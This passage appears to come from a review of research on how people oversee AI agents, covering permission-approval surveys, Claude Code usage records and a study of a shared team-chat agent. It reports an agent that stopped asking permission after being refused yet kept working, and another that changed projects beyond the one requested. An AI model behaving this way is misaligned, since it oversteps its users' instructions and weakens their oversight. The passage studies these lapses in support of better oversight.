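People judged an agent's permission request by its risk, how much access it would give the agent and whether it made sense for the task. Some 77% of survey respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work said they read nothing, tested the result and released it.

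Several interviewees also skipped the reasoning that the agent displayed, or gave up on it because there was too much. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes did so, yet 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. These practitioners wanted more inspectability even though they already had more transparency than they could use. This is reasonable, because people have to follow scrolling reasoning during every task but only need to consult a record when something goes wrong.

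Two incidents show the limits of approving actions one by one. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had permission to make these changes, but they went beyond what the interviewee had asked for.

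Careful review of the finished code does not make up for hasty approvals, because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no sign in the code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

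### What people report and what the records show

These surveys and interviews contain only people's own accounts of what they do. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has records of what its users did. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on approvals and settings. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a language model to attribute each important decision in about 400,000 sessions to the person or the agent.

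| Subject | What people reported | What Claude Code's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests | 48% said they read them carefully | Users approved 97% |
| Standing permission | 22% said they refuse it and want to be asked each time | 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for typed system commands |
| Plans | Developers put much of their oversight into planning | Users rejected 39% of plans, and made about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of decisions about how to carry them out |

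The accounts and the records are most consistent about planning. Both suggest that people mainly decide what the agent should do and leave it to work out how. The 39% figure does not measure how many plans were bad, because users may reject a plan just to request a change.

The approval rate is harder to interpret. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader would approve 97 and someone who never reads them would approve all 100, so a 97% rate is close to what either would produce. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, which fits what some interviewees said about themselves, but the company published the figure to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check. Data on how long people spent on each request would help distinguish those who read the requests from those who didn't.

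People who approve all of an agent's actions in advance may still watch what it does. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues cite records showing that experienced users also interrupt it more often. These users may have switched from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

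Interviews can show why people behave as they do, which records like these cannot. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it was easier to change a design than finished code, which is a good reason to examine plans more closely than commands. Interviews also reveal things that researchers would not have known to count, such as the agent that stopped asking after a refusal.

Interviews are poor evidence of how common anything is. Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, recruited their 17 developers through professional contacts and chose people who used agents heavily. Surveys reach more people, but some responses are unreliable. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 251 that were completed implausibly fast and one in which a written answer began "A strong survey response would be:". Answers also depend on the wording and format of the questions. In the survey by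 Salerno and colleagues, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the people the researchers interviewed described partial understanding or none. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions that expose gaps in understanding that a tick-box answer would hide.

These studies also cannot easily show what causes what. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. It seems unlikely that learning about incidents made developers careless. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

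People also cannot tell an interviewer about lapses they never noticed. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had not realised they were no longer checking properly until something visibly failed, in one case a citation to an article that did not exist.

### An agent in the team chat

A coding agent usually works for one person. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Google researchers Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an agent that a whole team shared and that could act without being asked. More than 20 teams in one company added it to their chats and documents, where it filed bug reports, arranged meetings, summarised discussions and sometimes sent people private messages about their tone. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but they did not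 choose the participants or see the raw interviews.

The agent was sometimes very useful. When a technical lead asked it for an interesting design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. But like the agents in the Assembly, it treated old documents as current and mistook differences between versions for errors. One morning a team found a string of its comments on their documents, and several developers had to stop work to deal with them.

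Some participants said the agent's presence changed how they talked. One felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. Another had valued the frankness of the team's chat and thought the agent undermined it. Some people moved to private channels without the agent, and in one team they did so to discuss hiring. A participant also described a bystander effect. When someone asked for help and the agent replied, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled, even if the reply didn't help.

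Qadri and colleagues did not measure whether people spoke less freely or used the chat less. One participant only guessed that the team was using the chat less. Message counts from before and after the agent arrived could test this, provided the researchers also counted messages in teams without an agent, since chats go quiet for other reasons too. It is also unclear which of the agent's features put people off. It was chatty, volunteered opinions and commented on people's manners. An agent that spoke only when addressed might have had much less effect, although it would still have read everything.

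### Who can see whom

The agent could read the team's messages and files, but the team could not see how it interpreted them. One participant asked it to respond less often and it agreed, but the participant did not know where in its memory it had stored the instruction, or whether it had stored it at all. The same participant called the agent a black box, and another said it took some work to find out how best to communicate with it. Research on transparency is mostly about how much a machine should show people, but here the machine could also see people's messages and files. Everyone had signed a consent form before the agent joined their team, but one participant still felt that it had been "thrust upon us".

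An agent can also expose a member's unfinished work to the rest of the team. One participant had put an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was coming along well. The agent then posted a link to it. The whole team may already have had access to the folder, but until then the participant had controlled when they would look at the poster.

The developers had built in several protections. Anyone could add a tag to a message or document to stop the agent reading it. The agent kept what people told it in private out of the group chat. It was supposed to send private messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, although one participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing.

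Because private and group conversations were kept separate, the agent could not use what it heard in private when working with the group. A good project manager who hears in private that someone is struggling can adjust the schedule without saying why. Without this separation, information may reach people it was not meant for. Some teams used one agent, with one memory, in several chats, and a participant worried that something from a group of 20 might reappear in a group of 1,500. Another pointed out that even engineers sometimes misjudge what they can share, so a fixed rule is unlikely to get it right.

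Letting people inspect the agent's memory would address the complaint that they cannot tell what it has stored. But if everyone on the team could read all of it, they would see one another's private conversations. A safer arrangement, which nobody in these studies tried, might let each person see and correct what the agent has recorded about them or learned from them.

The scientific team in the Microsoft case lost the reasons for its decisions because much of its discussion went unrecorded, whereas some people at Google moved their discussions elsewhere because an agent was reading them. Recording everything would therefore be a poor remedy for drift, since people might move their frankest discussions off the record first. Lindley and colleagues recommend keeping only the reasoning that people would later need to judge a decision. The scientific team could do that by ending each question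 loop with a few lines, agreed by everyone present, on what they decided and why. The agent would then have the reasons for each decision, and people could still think aloud without leaving a transcript.
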